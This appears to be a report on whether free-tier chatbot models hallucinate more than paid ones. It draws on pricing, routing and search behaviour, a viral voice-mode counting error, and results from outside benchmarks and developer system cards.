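| | GPT-5.6 Luna before July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna from July 30 | GPT-6 Luna from September 22 |
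|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | $0.0024 | $0.0005 | $0.0002 |
| Answer with one search | $0.0310 | $0.0142 | $0.0120 |
| Ratio | 13 | 30 | 60 |

The extra cost of a checked answer fell from almost three cents to just over one in less than eight weeks, so in absolute terms there is less reason to avoid searching. But nearly all of the remaining extra cost is the search fee, which didn't fall with the price of tokens, so a search now costs more relative to an answer from memory than it did in July. A company that budgets by the answer might still see searching as the expensive part.

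Caching widens the gap a little further. It lets a model reuse its earlier processing of repeated text, such as the standing instructions at the start of every chat. OpenAI takes 90 percent off the input price for such text (Pogorelec, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*). The discount does little for a web page the model is reading for the first time.

Prices had changed little by late November. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, still shows $2 and $10 for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and $10 for a thousand searches. It lists GPT-6 Luna only at a discounted $0.05 and $0.25, half the launch price. The other models have the same discount, so Luna's standard price is probably unchanged.

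### Who decides to search

In most current chatbots, the model can start a search by writing a query instead of an answer. Its training and the company's instructions affect how likely it is to do this for different kinds of question. A company could reduce searches without a rule against them by rewarding the model in training for answering quickly. The model would then search less, even if nobody had decided that it should skip checks.

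OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search automatically "when your question would benefit from current information". That description suits questions about weather, prices and news, but it fits the footbridge badly, because the bridge opened in 1926 and that date won't change. If the model applies something like this test, it will search for facts that change and rely on memory for obscure facts that don't, which the theory of hallucination predicts it will get wrong. However, one sentence on a help page is not the full rule, and ChatGPT may also search when its confidence in an answer is low.

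A separate routing system can decide how much a model reasons. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this router also sent conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer, until an October update enabled the faster GPT-5 Instant to handle them equally well. In June 2026, the default GPT-5.5 Instant could still pass "more complex tasks" to the slower GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI says that with GPT-6, ChatGPT can add reasoning when a user has selected the Instant setting, at least on its workplace plans.

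A question's complexity is a poor guide to the risk of hallucination. A long logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while a simple-looking question such as "When did the footbridge open?" depends on a fact that a small model may not have learned. A router that sorts questions by apparent difficulty could easily send the footbridge question to the fastest model with the least reasoning.

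Users can also start a search themselves from ChatGPT's menu, even without signing in, and free users can press Think. Both options suggest that OpenAI doesn't reserve checking for people who pay. They help less when users have no reason to doubt the answer, because users have to choose them before they see it.

From March 18, 2026, free users who chose the equivalent of today's Think button got more reasoning, but from a weaker model. The option gave Free and Go users GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, while paying users had the full GPT-5.4 Thinking and dropped to the mini version only when they reached their limit.

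### What OpenAI discloses about its defaults

Most people who use ChatGPT see a model that is reasoning about as little as the product allows. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety report on the versions of Sol and Luna made for ChatGPT, OpenAI says it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings "in order to capture performance for the vast majority of usage". It tested for dangerous capabilities at the highest effort, to find the upper limit of what the models can do.

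This supports part of the popular explanation, since most answers get very little of this kind of checking. But the statement covers both Sol and Luna, so it also applies to many paying subscribers. It is about reasoning rather than searching, and a model on a low reasoning setting can still search.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to establish. On January 10, 2026, it reduced the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model chosen mostly by paying users, saying that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut on February 3 "based on testing". In January it had also accidentally shortened the Extended setting, which it restored on February 4, so for more than three weeks people who chose longer thinking got less than that setting had previously given them. These changes show that a company can easily alter how much checking a model does without changing the model's name.

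Speed is a plausible motive, because people pay for it. OpenAI's Ultrafast service for developers costs three times the standard price for GPT-6.2 Sol, while developers who can wait up to eight hours for an answer pay 40 percent less. Free users can't pay for faster answers, but they can leave the app if answers are slow. Less reasoning also saves OpenAI money, so both motives lead to the same decision and are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

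OpenAI may keep the default reasoning effort low more to shorten the wait than to save money, since extra reasoning costs so little. Three thousand extra tokens from GPT-6 Luna cost about a seventh of a cent, and they might make answers much more accurate. Pogorelec reports that in OpenAI's test on conversations where users had reported errors, Luna at higher effort matched GPT-5.6 Sol for about one-hundredth of the cost. Money is a more likely reason to limit searching, because the search fee is much larger than the cost of the tokens.

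Other documents show that cost affects the design of the free tier in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna's previous version as a model for cost-sensitive, high-volume work and compares it to the "nano" models of earlier families, which were smaller than the minis. When GPT-5.5 was the default, the message limits for free users could vary with system conditions. OpenAI also limits how much reasoning subscribers can use, which suggests that reasoning costs it money.

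OpenAI has not published the rules its models and routers use to determine when ChatGPT searches, so the claim that they skip searches to save money is a reasonable inference from prices and incentives. But a model might also fail to search because its developer wanted quick answers, or because the model did not detect that its answer was a guess.

### The ChatGPT Voice case

A viral video from September 2026 shows ChatGPT's voice mode failing to get help that was available. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Husk, a content creator, asked it how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, although the word has four. It then spelled the word correctly and still counted three. Husk corrected it repeatedly, but it never changed its answer. It had also said that it was running on GPT-6.

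An OpenAI employee told Husk that the voice mode was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1. This model can pass a question to a stronger one, which OpenAI calls delegating, but it hadn't done so in this conversation. Husk asked why a user's objection wouldn't make it delegate, and the employee called this a "good point".

*GPT-Live*, a safety document OpenAI published at the launch, lists GPT-Live-1 as the default voice model for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini as the model for free users. If the employee named the right model, Husk was probably using a paid account. Landymore suggests that OpenAI sometimes deliberately gives users' questions to an inferior model, but the employee described a failure to pass a question on to a better one. These details don't fit well with the explanation that OpenAI gave a free user a cheap model that saved money by not passing the question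 on.

Delegating would also have cost very little. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1. Four days before the video, it had given ChatGPT Voice access to GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive general model at the time, depending on the user's plan. At list prices, a 200-token reply from Astra costs one cent, the same as twelve seconds of GPT-Live-1. Processing the conversation as input costs extra. The user would not have had to wait in silence either. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, an advantage of the design is that the voice model can keep talking while another model works in the background.

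A simpler explanation is that GPT-Live-1 didn't classify the question as one it needed help with. If the voice model itself determines when to call another model, high confidence in a wrong answer, such as three e's, makes that call unlikely. Husk's objections evidently didn't lower that confidence enough. The same problem can affect searching, since a model with high confidence in the wrong year for a footbridge may not look it up.

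Letter counting is an unusual weakness, and one conversation can't show how often Voice fails to delegate. But the mistake recurred when Husk put the same question to GPT-Live-1 after its release in July. It answered "two", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*.

### How to test whether small models search too little

Prices and anecdotes can't show whether small models search less than they should. A fair experiment would give a small and a large model the same questions, search tool and reasoning effort. Because a small model can answer less from memory and so needs to search more, the experiment would first have to run each model several times without the tool to find out which questions it can answer reliably.

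Counting searches alone would give the wrong result, because the models differ in how many they need. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the small model can answer 400 correctly without searching and the large one 700. The small model then needs to search on 600 questions and the large one on 300. If, with the search tool, the small model searches on 450 and the large one on 280, the small model skips at least 150 searches it needs and the large one at least 20. The small model's higher search count therefore doesn't refute the claim that cheap models skip verification. Both numbers of skipped searches could be higher, because some searches may have been on questions the model could already answer.

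Experimenters who use the developer version of a model would miss whatever ChatGPT adds, including instructions, routing and limits. To learn about the free tier, they would have to put the same questions to free and paid accounts and record which answers involved a search. Even a large difference in search rates wouldn't establish the cause, since OpenAI might have tuned Luna to search less, or Luna might be worse at identifying questions it can't answer without searching.

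Some evidence suggests that small models can notice this. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. A model that can tell when to say "I don't know" could use the same signal to start a search. A single instruction to guess almost entirely stopped GPT-5-mini from abstaining, so how often a small model checks may depend as much on its developer's instructions as on its size.

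## Benchmarks: error rates by model size and price

Benchmarks compare small and large models more fairly than anecdotes do, because every model gets the same questions and the same marking. In tests by outside researchers, small models nearly always answer fewer questions correctly than large ones. Whether they also give more false answers depends largely on how often they decline to answer. Most of these tests have models answer from memory, and only a few let them search the web.

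### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An AI program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or reworded the ambiguous ones. Each question has one short answer. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as an abstention.

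The models have no web access and are instructed to answer only if confident. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

This formula takes only the questions that a model failed to get right and gives the share of them that it answered wrongly. For example, a model with an accuracy of 68.4 percent and a hallucination rate of 70 percent failed on 31.6 percent of the questions. It gave wrong answers to 70 percent of those, which is about 22 percent of all questions, not 70 percent.

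Real models come close to this example. On the version of the test used until October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 percent and an overall score of 43 at its highest reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The difference, 24 percent, is the share of wrong answers, which makes the model's hallucination rate about 73 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

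The next table converts these figures, and four from Jackson and colleagues, into more familiar error rates. The last two columns and the hallucination rates for Opus and Fable are calculated. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (small) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
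| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but the highest share of wrong answers among those it gave. It abstained on most questions and was wrong more often than right on the rest. Fable 5.1 was wrong on about as many questions as Haiku, but answered four times as many correctly. The last column is the one to check when deciding whether to believe an answer, and Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate predicts it poorly.

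In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 still reached an accuracy of 79 percent and a score of 67 on the harder set, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 12 percent of the questions. Its hallucination rate works out at 57 percent, but this is a share of only the 21 percent of questions it did not answer correctly.

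### Small models that rarely guess

Some very small models have among the lowest hallucination rates. On the old version of AA-Omniscience, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. On the current version, two of Google's Gemini 4 models lead with 4 percent, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8 percent. These rates show that a small model doesn't have to make things up all the time, but they don't show that tiny models are useful sources of facts, because a model could get a rate of zero by abstaining on every question. In the 2025 ranking, a model that never answered would have come fourth of 36 on the overall score.

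OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at the other extreme, with a hallucination rate of 92 percent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. GPT-6 Astra, its more expensive successor at the top of OpenAI's range, had a rate of 51 percent and scored 4 points higher on accuracy.

Price is a poor predictor of this kind of caution. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol and guessed much less, but Sol cost far more than tiny models that guessed less than either. More expensive models are usually more capable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* puts Astra at 61 on a general index of ability and Luna, the small model, at 52, both at maximum effort. At low effort, Astra cost $0.46 per task and Luna $0.01.

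Larger models do seem to give more right answers. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on the test at the time, which Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested might be due to its three trillion parameters, a number Elon Musk had just revealed. The same article attributed Anthropic's lead on the overall score to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 gave more than twice as many right answers as its smaller Haiku 4.5, but also more wrong ones. The two models come from slightly different generations, so size may not be the only reason.

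These results depend on the instruction to answer only when confident. Kalai and colleagues showed that one added line can greatly change how often a model guesses. Users of free chatbots rarely tell them not to answer when in doubt, and can't see the company's own instructions on this.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the details

AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time. For *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked for descriptions of about 200 words, which are closer to what a chatbot usually writes. They picked people, businesses, paintings and other subjects at random from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and asked for three particular facts to be included in each description. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. Each of 25 models answered ten sets of 150 questions from memory.

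Software first compared each answer with the subject's description on Wikipedia. If the two were too different, it marked the answer as describing the wrong thing. It then checked the three facts in the answers that passed.

Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong subject in 54.75 percent of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91 percent for large commercial models. The gap was much smaller for errors of detail, which affected about 52 percent of the facts from the smaller models and about 27 percent from the large ones.

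The better models' mistakes are harder to notice. About 40 percent of their answers that passed the first check had exactly one wrong or missing fact, and about 41 percent had none. A reader will probably notice a biography of the wrong person but miss a wrong place of birth in an otherwise correct one. The count overstates false statements, though, because it includes omissions as errors.

The averages hide large differences in abstention. Comparing small and large models from the same developer makes them visible:

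| Model | Abstained | Wrong subject, of answers attempted | Wrong or missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 21.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini almost never abstained, and it described the wrong subject twice as often as GPT-4.1. GPT-5 mini abstained on half the questions, and on the rest it described the right subject about as often as GPT-5. It knows less than GPT-5 but presumably skipped the harder questions. Robertson and colleagues consider this much abstention a problem in its own right, and suggest that a model that declines to answer should tell the user where to look.

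The automatic checks agreed with human judgments 79 percent of the time on the subject and 88 percent on the facts. That agreement is high enough to distinguish 55 percent from 12 percent, but too low to rank GPT-5 mini above GPT-5.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Every question in KGHaluBench has an answer. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) instead wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfill and gave them to 17 models with public weights, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were impossible in principle, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a data stream of any length. Others named a software package or feature that sounded real but had never existed. The right response was to point out the problem with the request.

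| Share of requests on which models made something up | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent names | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

The larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, but only somewhat better at recognizing invented names. One likely reason is that textbooks explain why certain tasks are impossible, but no source lists all the package names that don't exist. When Dasu and colleagues asked for help with a made-up package called dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. The largest model supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers can be dangerous, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to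 invent.

Even the improvement on impossible tasks may not be due to size alone. The four smallest models came out in 2023 and 2024 and the five largest in 2025 and 2026, so the table also compares old models with new ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a better test because they differ mainly in size. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions both made something up on 46 percent of the requests. The larger one did slightly better on impossible tasks, making something up on 26 percent of them compared with 30 percent for the smaller one, but it did no better on invented names.

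Differences between requests explained 34 percent of the variation in results, while differences between models explained 15 percent. Models made things up on 64 percent of requests phrased as work on internal documentation, but on only 43 percent of those from someone who said they were learning the language. They caught 86 percent of misspelled package names, probably because a typo looks more suspicious than a well-formed invented name. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 matching requests that could be fulfilled.

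A free chatbot faces the same difficulty when someone asks when Harwick Fell's second footbridge opened, because Harwick Fell never built one. The question implies that the bridge exists, and a larger model may not be much more likely to correct the mistake.

### Answers from a supplied text

A chatbot that searches the web has to find relevant pages and then read them correctly. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) tested only the reading. They gave five models Wikipedia passages that contained the answers to 1,000 questions in each of four languages, and a trained classifier marked any part of a model's answer that the passage didn't support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported part.

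| Model and parameters | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito (Qwen), 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito (Llama), 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The smallest model was clearly the worst in every language. Above 12 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference. The 14-billion model was the best in German, and the 32-billion model narrowly beat the 70-billion one in English and Icelandic. Language mattered more. The 70-billion model added unsupported information to 3 percent of its English answers and 19 percent of its Icelandic ones.

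The classifier was trained on false answers that GPT-5-mini had written for that purpose, and in tests it labeled about 90 percent of tokens correctly in Danish and German. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may overcount errors in smaller languages, so part of the gap between English and Icelandic may come from the classifier. Differences of one or two points between models mean little. Still, the test suggests that a medium-sized model's answers can be about as faithful to an English page as those of a model several times larger.

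Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, includes Vectara's leaderboard alongside AA-Omniscience. Vectara ranks models by how faithfully they summarize documents they are given, while AA-Omniscience tests whether they can recall facts without a source text. A small model with little stored knowledge could therefore do well on Vectara's test and badly on AA-Omniscience.

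### HalluHard: longer conversations with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to real use, with long answers, follow-up questions and, for two models, web search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony about a defendant's travel plans. Another model writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

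To grade the answers in law, research and medicine, an automatic judge extracts up to five claims from each answer. For each claim, it looks up the cited source, reads the full text where possible, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one claim cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

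Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The overall average therefore combines a rate per claim in the other three fields with a rate per answer in programming. A true statement with a wrong citation also counts as a hallucination. For these reasons, GPT-5 nano's score of 85 percent doesn't mean that 85 percent of what it wrote was false.

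| Hallucination rate, % | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 87 | 86 | 37 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
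| GPT-5.2 thinking | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |

Without search, the larger models in both families did better on average. The gap was almost 20 points between Claude Haiku and Opus, but only about 4 between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Fan and colleagues write that errors fell with size in every field, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 were level in medicine. The medical claims may have been too hard to distinguish the two models, since both failed on more than 90% of them. Duck.ai offered both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to free users.

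On the legal questions, turning on low-effort reasoning cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 46.4 to 28.8 percent. This was most of the benefit, as the rate was 33.5 percent at medium effort and 25.7 percent at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 percent at every effort level tested. With more effort, both models also cited more sources, which gave them more chances to get one wrong. It therefore matters whether a free chatbot running at its lowest setting uses a little reasoning or none.

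In the fields that required citations, error rates rose as the conversation continued. Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, so mistakes can carry over between answers, much as Chakrabarti found within a single long answer. In programming, the error rate fell. Follow-up questions there tended to be narrower, such as asking the model to fix one function, which gave it fewer chances to make things up.

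Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to find out when they abstain. Models abstained more often on artworks and papers that the researchers had made up than on real but obscure ones, perhaps because traces of the real ones in their training data make them more likely to guess. This seems to contradict the programming study, in which models readily accepted invented packages. The wording may explain part of the difference, because a question about a painting prompts the model to assess whether it recognizes the painting, while a request to use a package for a task focuses it on the task.

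### Does search close the gap between small and large models?

Search reduced the average hallucination rate by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2 thinking and about 30 for Claude Opus 4.5. It helped most in research and medicine, where the models had the most trouble citing documents from memory. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

With search, the models nearly always cited real sources, and most of the remaining errors were claims that those sources didn't support. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but the share whose content the source didn't support only fell from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. For Opus, the first share fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent and the second from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. The models made these errors partly because they couldn't open PDF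 files from the links they found. Such an answer is harder for a user to check than one with an invented reference, because the link works and the source is about the right subject.

Fan and colleagues gave search only to these two models, so they couldn't test whether it narrows the gap between sizes. There is good reason to expect that it would, because small models mainly lack knowledge, which search supplies, and the reading test suggests that medium-sized models can use a supplied page well. Search also had a larger effect than size did within the GPT-5 family, where nano and the standard model were 13 points apart. A small model with search may therefore be more reliable than a larger one without it.

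On the other hand, searching well takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and abbreviations in a question before it can write a good query, and that a poorly calibrated model may not search when it should. A small model could also be worse at choosing among pages or combining them. Memory and skill in using search are separate to some extent, since of the two large models, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus without search but worse with it.

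When a chatbot can search the web, the effect of model size on accuracy probably depends on the question. For short facts that one page can settle, models have little room left to improve. Fan and colleagues cite SimpleQA accuracies with search of 90 percent for GPT-4o, an older model, and 95.1 percent for GPT-5 thinking. Both are near the maximum, since about 3 percent of the benchmark's questions are thought to be faulty. Without search, GPT-5 answered about half of the questions correctly in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. If a free chatbot searches for the opening year of a footbridge and finds the town council's page, the size of its model should hardly matter. Size might matter a good deal for a long answer about medical guidelines, but testing this would require running GPT-5 nano and mini on HalluHard again with search turned on.

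### How far the results apply to free chatbots

All these benchmarks use difficult questions, some of them deliberately. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many leading developers to make sure they were hard enough. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1 percent without web access on LongFact, an older test about well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, the same family's average rates ranged from about 65 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5 nano. None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use, though everyday questions such as how long to boil an egg are closer to LongFact's.

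Choosing questions that the best models fail may also understate the gap between large and small models, because it removes many questions that only large models can answer.

AI models grade most of the answers in these benchmarks. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers on research. They agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of the judgments about content, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 87.9 percent. That agreement is fairly high, but the sample is small and comes from one field. Since the same judge grades every model, comparisons between models are more reliable than the error rates themselves. Leaked questions are less of a concern, at least for AA-Omniscience, because scores across 86 models on its public questions almost exactly matched those on the questions that Artificial Analysis keeps private.

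The researchers also used the developer API, which leaves out the consumer app's own instructions and routing. The top models on AA-Omniscience often run at the highest reasoning effort, far above the app's usual setting. The small OpenAI models in KGHaluBench and HalluHard came out in 2025, well before GPT-6 Luna.

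## What developers measure in their own products

Companies can test the exact version of a model that their chatbot uses, which outside researchers often can't. When OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT in August 2026, it used a new version and kept the July one in Work and Codex, so outside tests of the July version may not apply to the answers free users got in ordinary chats. Companies also have records of what people ask, and their own tests of factual accuracy come closer to everyday use than public benchmarks do. Some of these tests compare the free and paid models directly. But companies also choose the questions, build the grader and decide which results to advertise.

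Most of these results appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

### GPT-5 with and without thinking

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, in which the models could browse the web. Another model picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them online. GPT-5's thinking model got 4.5 percent of its claims wrong, compared with 9.6 percent for the fast model that ChatGPT used by default. At least one major error appeared in 4.8 percent of the thinking model's answers and 11.6 percent of the fast model's.

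The fast model was the default for both free and paying users at the time, so this mainly compared more reasoning with less. Both models could search, so it also shows that web access alone doesn't prevent errors. The fast model may have searched less often or read the pages less accurately.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives the smaller GPT-5 models' results on public tests of long answers. In FActScore, models write biographies, and in LongFact, they answer questions about either general concepts or particular people, places and things. The table shows the share of claims that were wrong when the models had no web access.

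| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| LongFact, particular things | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 2.8% | 3.5% | 7.3% |

Model size made little difference on general concepts, which thousands of web pages explain. On biographies, the nano model made 2.6 times as many errors as the standard model, as the theory of rare facts would predict. The mini model was close to the standard model on all three tests. With browsing on, the standard model's error rate on biographies was about 1 percent.

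Percentages from different system cards are hard to compare. In OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1 percent of claims and 7.3 percent of answers, according to the news site aigazine. The error rate for claims is about a quarter of that in the 2025 card, but the rate for answers is about 50 percent higher. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the prompts, the way the grader divides an answer into claims, or the definition of an error.

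Comparisons within one card are more informative, and they show that a newer model is not always more accurate. In the GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor, with errors in 1.5 percent of claims and 8.8 percent of answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than both, with errors in 0.8 percent of claims and 5.8 percent of answers.

### Luna and Sol in August 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card, compares Luna, the new free model, and Sol, the paid one, with GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been the default for both groups. OpenAI used three sets of prompts:

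- Factuality-heavy prompts are typical of real ChatGPT conversations in which the answer depends on many facts. OpenAI calls this its primary set.
- User-flagged prompts come from conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
- High-stakes prompts are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check the answers for factual errors and measured the claim error rate and the response error rate.

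Luna's error rate was over 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the high-stakes prompts, but only about 30 percent lower on the other two sets. Sol's was about 60 percent lower on all three. These figures imply that on the factuality-heavy prompts, the free model, Luna, had about 1.75 times the error rate of the paid model, Sol (70 percent of GPT-5.5 Instant's rate versus 40 percent).

| Prompt set | Luna's errors per 100 by GPT-5.5 Instant | Sol's errors per 100 by GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna ÷ Sol |
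|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | about 70 | about 40 | 1.75 |
| User-flagged | about 70 | about 40 | 1.75 |
| High-stakes | under 40 | about 40 | about 1 |

OpenAI rounded the cuts. If each was off by up to three percentage points, the true ratio on the first two sets would be between about 1.6 and 2.0. OpenAI calls Sol's improvements statistically significant but doesn't describe Luna's that way, so Luna's smaller cuts may be less certain.

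OpenAI advertised, and news sites repeated, Luna's best result, a 62 percent reduction in answers with an error on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. The improvement on the primary set was half as large. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* gives a figure of about 68 percent for Sol. If this figure also refers to the high-stakes prompts, Luna gave about 1.2 times as many flawed answers to them as Sol (38/32).

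An earlier update, GPT-5.5 Instant, also helped most on high-stakes prompts. OpenAI said it made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on those prompts and 37.3 percent fewer on conversations that users had flagged, according to techyes, which appears to reprint an article from The Verge. OpenAI may have concentrated its training on medicine, law and finance, or the flagged conversations may contain more questions that are hard for every model.

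An answer with fewer errors can still be worse in other ways. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of medical questions for clinicians, Luna scored 44.1, GPT-5.5 Instant 38.4 and Sol 54.0. Luna's medical answers may contain few false statements and still leave out things a doctor would want to know.

Even so, people on the free tier probably got more accurate answers after August than before, although the paid tier improved more.

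### How much the August results show

The relative cuts don't show how likely an answer is to be wrong. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 50 of every 100 factuality-heavy answers, Luna would make errors in 35 and Sol in 20. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in only 5, the same cuts would leave 3.5 for Luna and 2 for Sol. Sol, the paid model, would therefore give users 15 fewer flawed answers per hundred than Luna in the first case and 1.5 fewer in the second. OpenAI warns that even the measured error rates don't apply to normal use, because it chose prompts on which models are especially likely to hallucinate.

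The user-flagged set is also biased toward the kinds of errors earlier models made, so a new model that makes different errors may score better on it without being more accurate overall. This could exaggerate the improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant if some of the flagged conversations came from that model. The bias should matter less for the comparison between Luna and Sol, since neither had been used in ordinary ChatGPT chats when users flagged the errors.

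People also report only the errors they notice. If someone in Harwick Fell believed a false date for the footbridge, that conversation would never enter the set. The flagged prompts therefore underrepresent the most convincing errors.

The comparison also depends on reasoning effort. If OpenAI ran the factuality tests at the lowest settings, as it did its safety tests, the ratio of 1.75 applies to quick answers from both models. Subscribers who move their slider up may have a larger advantage over free users, unless free users press Think just as often.

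The results don't establish that Luna skips verification. The card mentions web access for the grader but not for the two models, so Luna's extra errors could just as easily come from weaker memory as from fewer searches.

### What the grader can miss

Automatic graders also make mistakes. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had people check the same claims as the grader, and the two agreed on 75 percent of them. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader had correctly caught more errors than the people had. This is plausible, since a program can look up every claim without getting tired, but OpenAI itself judged who was right.

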